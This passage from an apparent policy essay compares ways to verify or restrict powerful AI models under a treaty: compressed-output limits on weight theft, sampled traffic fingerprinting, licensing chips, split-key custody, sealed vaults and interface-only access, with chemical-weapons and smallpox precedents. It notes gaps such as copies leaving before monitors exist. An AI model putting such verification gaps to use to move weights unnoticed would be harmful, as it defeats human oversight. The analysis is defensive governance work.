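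A less strict site could limit how much data leaves it. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* explains that text compresses better than weights do, so an operator can compress replies before sending them and set a lower limit. Suppose a million users each receive ten pages a day, or 30 gigabytes in all. A thief who took over the entire connection would need 13 days to send a 0.4-terabyte model. If the operator compressed the text fourfold and lowered the limit to match, the thief would need 54 days.

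Such limits stop outsiders, but a treaty is mainly concerned with the owner. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how a rival could check a site without reading its secrets. Devices on the network cables record all traffic, and the rival receives only hashes of the records. The rival later picks a random sample, and the operator runs the sampled records through an evaluation system that the rival trusts. If someone sent out a model in 1,000 recorded pieces and inspectors sampled 1% of the traffic, the chance of missing every piece would be about 1 in 23,000. The inspectors would still have to recognise a disguised piece. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* works out the recording in detail but doesn't try to find undeclared computers, so its method would miss a copy that left before the devices were installed.

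Monitoring of this kind can prevent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning if inspectors also check that the chips load only approved weights. Special chips could enforce the same rule. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes processors that encrypt any weights leaving them, block training runs above a set size and require a current licence for certain jobs. Engineers would first have to solve several technical problems. Scaffolding and extra inference would still be possible, though the fixed software and poor connections in a RAND-style building would hinder both.

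Two rival countries could also share custody of the weights. Engineers would encrypt the weights, split the key into two strings of random digits, each useless alone, and give one to each country. Neither country could run or train the model without the other. But the weights must be readable inside the chips while the model is running, and the country hosting the data centre might try to extract them. The two countries would therefore need hardware that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar need for a mutually trusted data centre for rerunning declared jobs. It warns that weights may become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, which would make governments unlikely to share custody of them. Each country could also shut down the other's service by withholding its half of the key.

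Sealed storage goes further, with the owner putting the weights on drives in a vault, disconnected from any network, and inspectors fixing seals to the door. This closes every upgrade route while the seals hold, but all of them reopen within hours if the owner breaks in. The benefit is that a break-in raises a clear alarm. The alarm may come late, though, because the owner could use an open model to prepare tasks and scoring programs beforehand. In the earlier example with 10,000 chips, other countries would again have only about 1.4 months after the alarm.

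Access through an interface suits a country or company that needs the model's answers but not its weights. Users can't retrain the model unless the host offers that service. They can still build scaffolding around it, buy more inference, and train an open model on its answers, though Brown and colleagues note that such copies are usually significantly weaker than the original. The host can still use every method of upgrading the model. If American companies hosted all the strong models, an interface would restrain China but not the United States.

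| Arrangement | RL and fine-tuning | Scaffolding | More inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored data centre | Closed if inspectors check which weights the chips load | Open, unless the software is fixed | Open, up to the site's capacity |
| Divided custody | Closed unless both sides agree | Open while the model runs | Open while the model runs |
| Sealed storage | Closed until someone breaks the seal | Closed until then | Closed until then |
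| Interface only | Closed to users, open to the host | Open | Open, up to any limit the host sets |

The last two routes stay open as long as a model is in ordinary use. Sealing the strongest models and running weaker ones in monitored data centres would close the most routes without destroying anything, but defenders and other users would lose the best models almost as completely as if those models had been deleted.

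### What happened to chemical weapons and smallpox

States have destroyed dangerous stocks under inspection before. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. The weakness of this process was its reliance on states' declarations. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, yet the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in March 2017. Hidden weights would take up far less space than hidden sarin and would need no special handling.

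Smallpox is the best-known case of keeping a stock instead. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union (now Russia). In 1996 the organisation's member states recommended destroying both in June 1999, but in 1999 they postponed this because some scientists wanted live virus for vaccine and drug research. In 2002 they let the collections stay without setting a new date, and both still existed more than forty years after eradication.

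The official count was also incomplete. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom at a government laboratory near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some containing live smallpox virus. According to the defector Ken Alibek, the Soviet Union produced the virus for weapons while it looked after one of the two collections.

Destroying the samples came to matter less because it could no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Scientists had published the virus's genome, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Similarly, deleting a model's weights would not guarantee that the model was gone as long as anyone had the data, the methods and enough chips to train it again.
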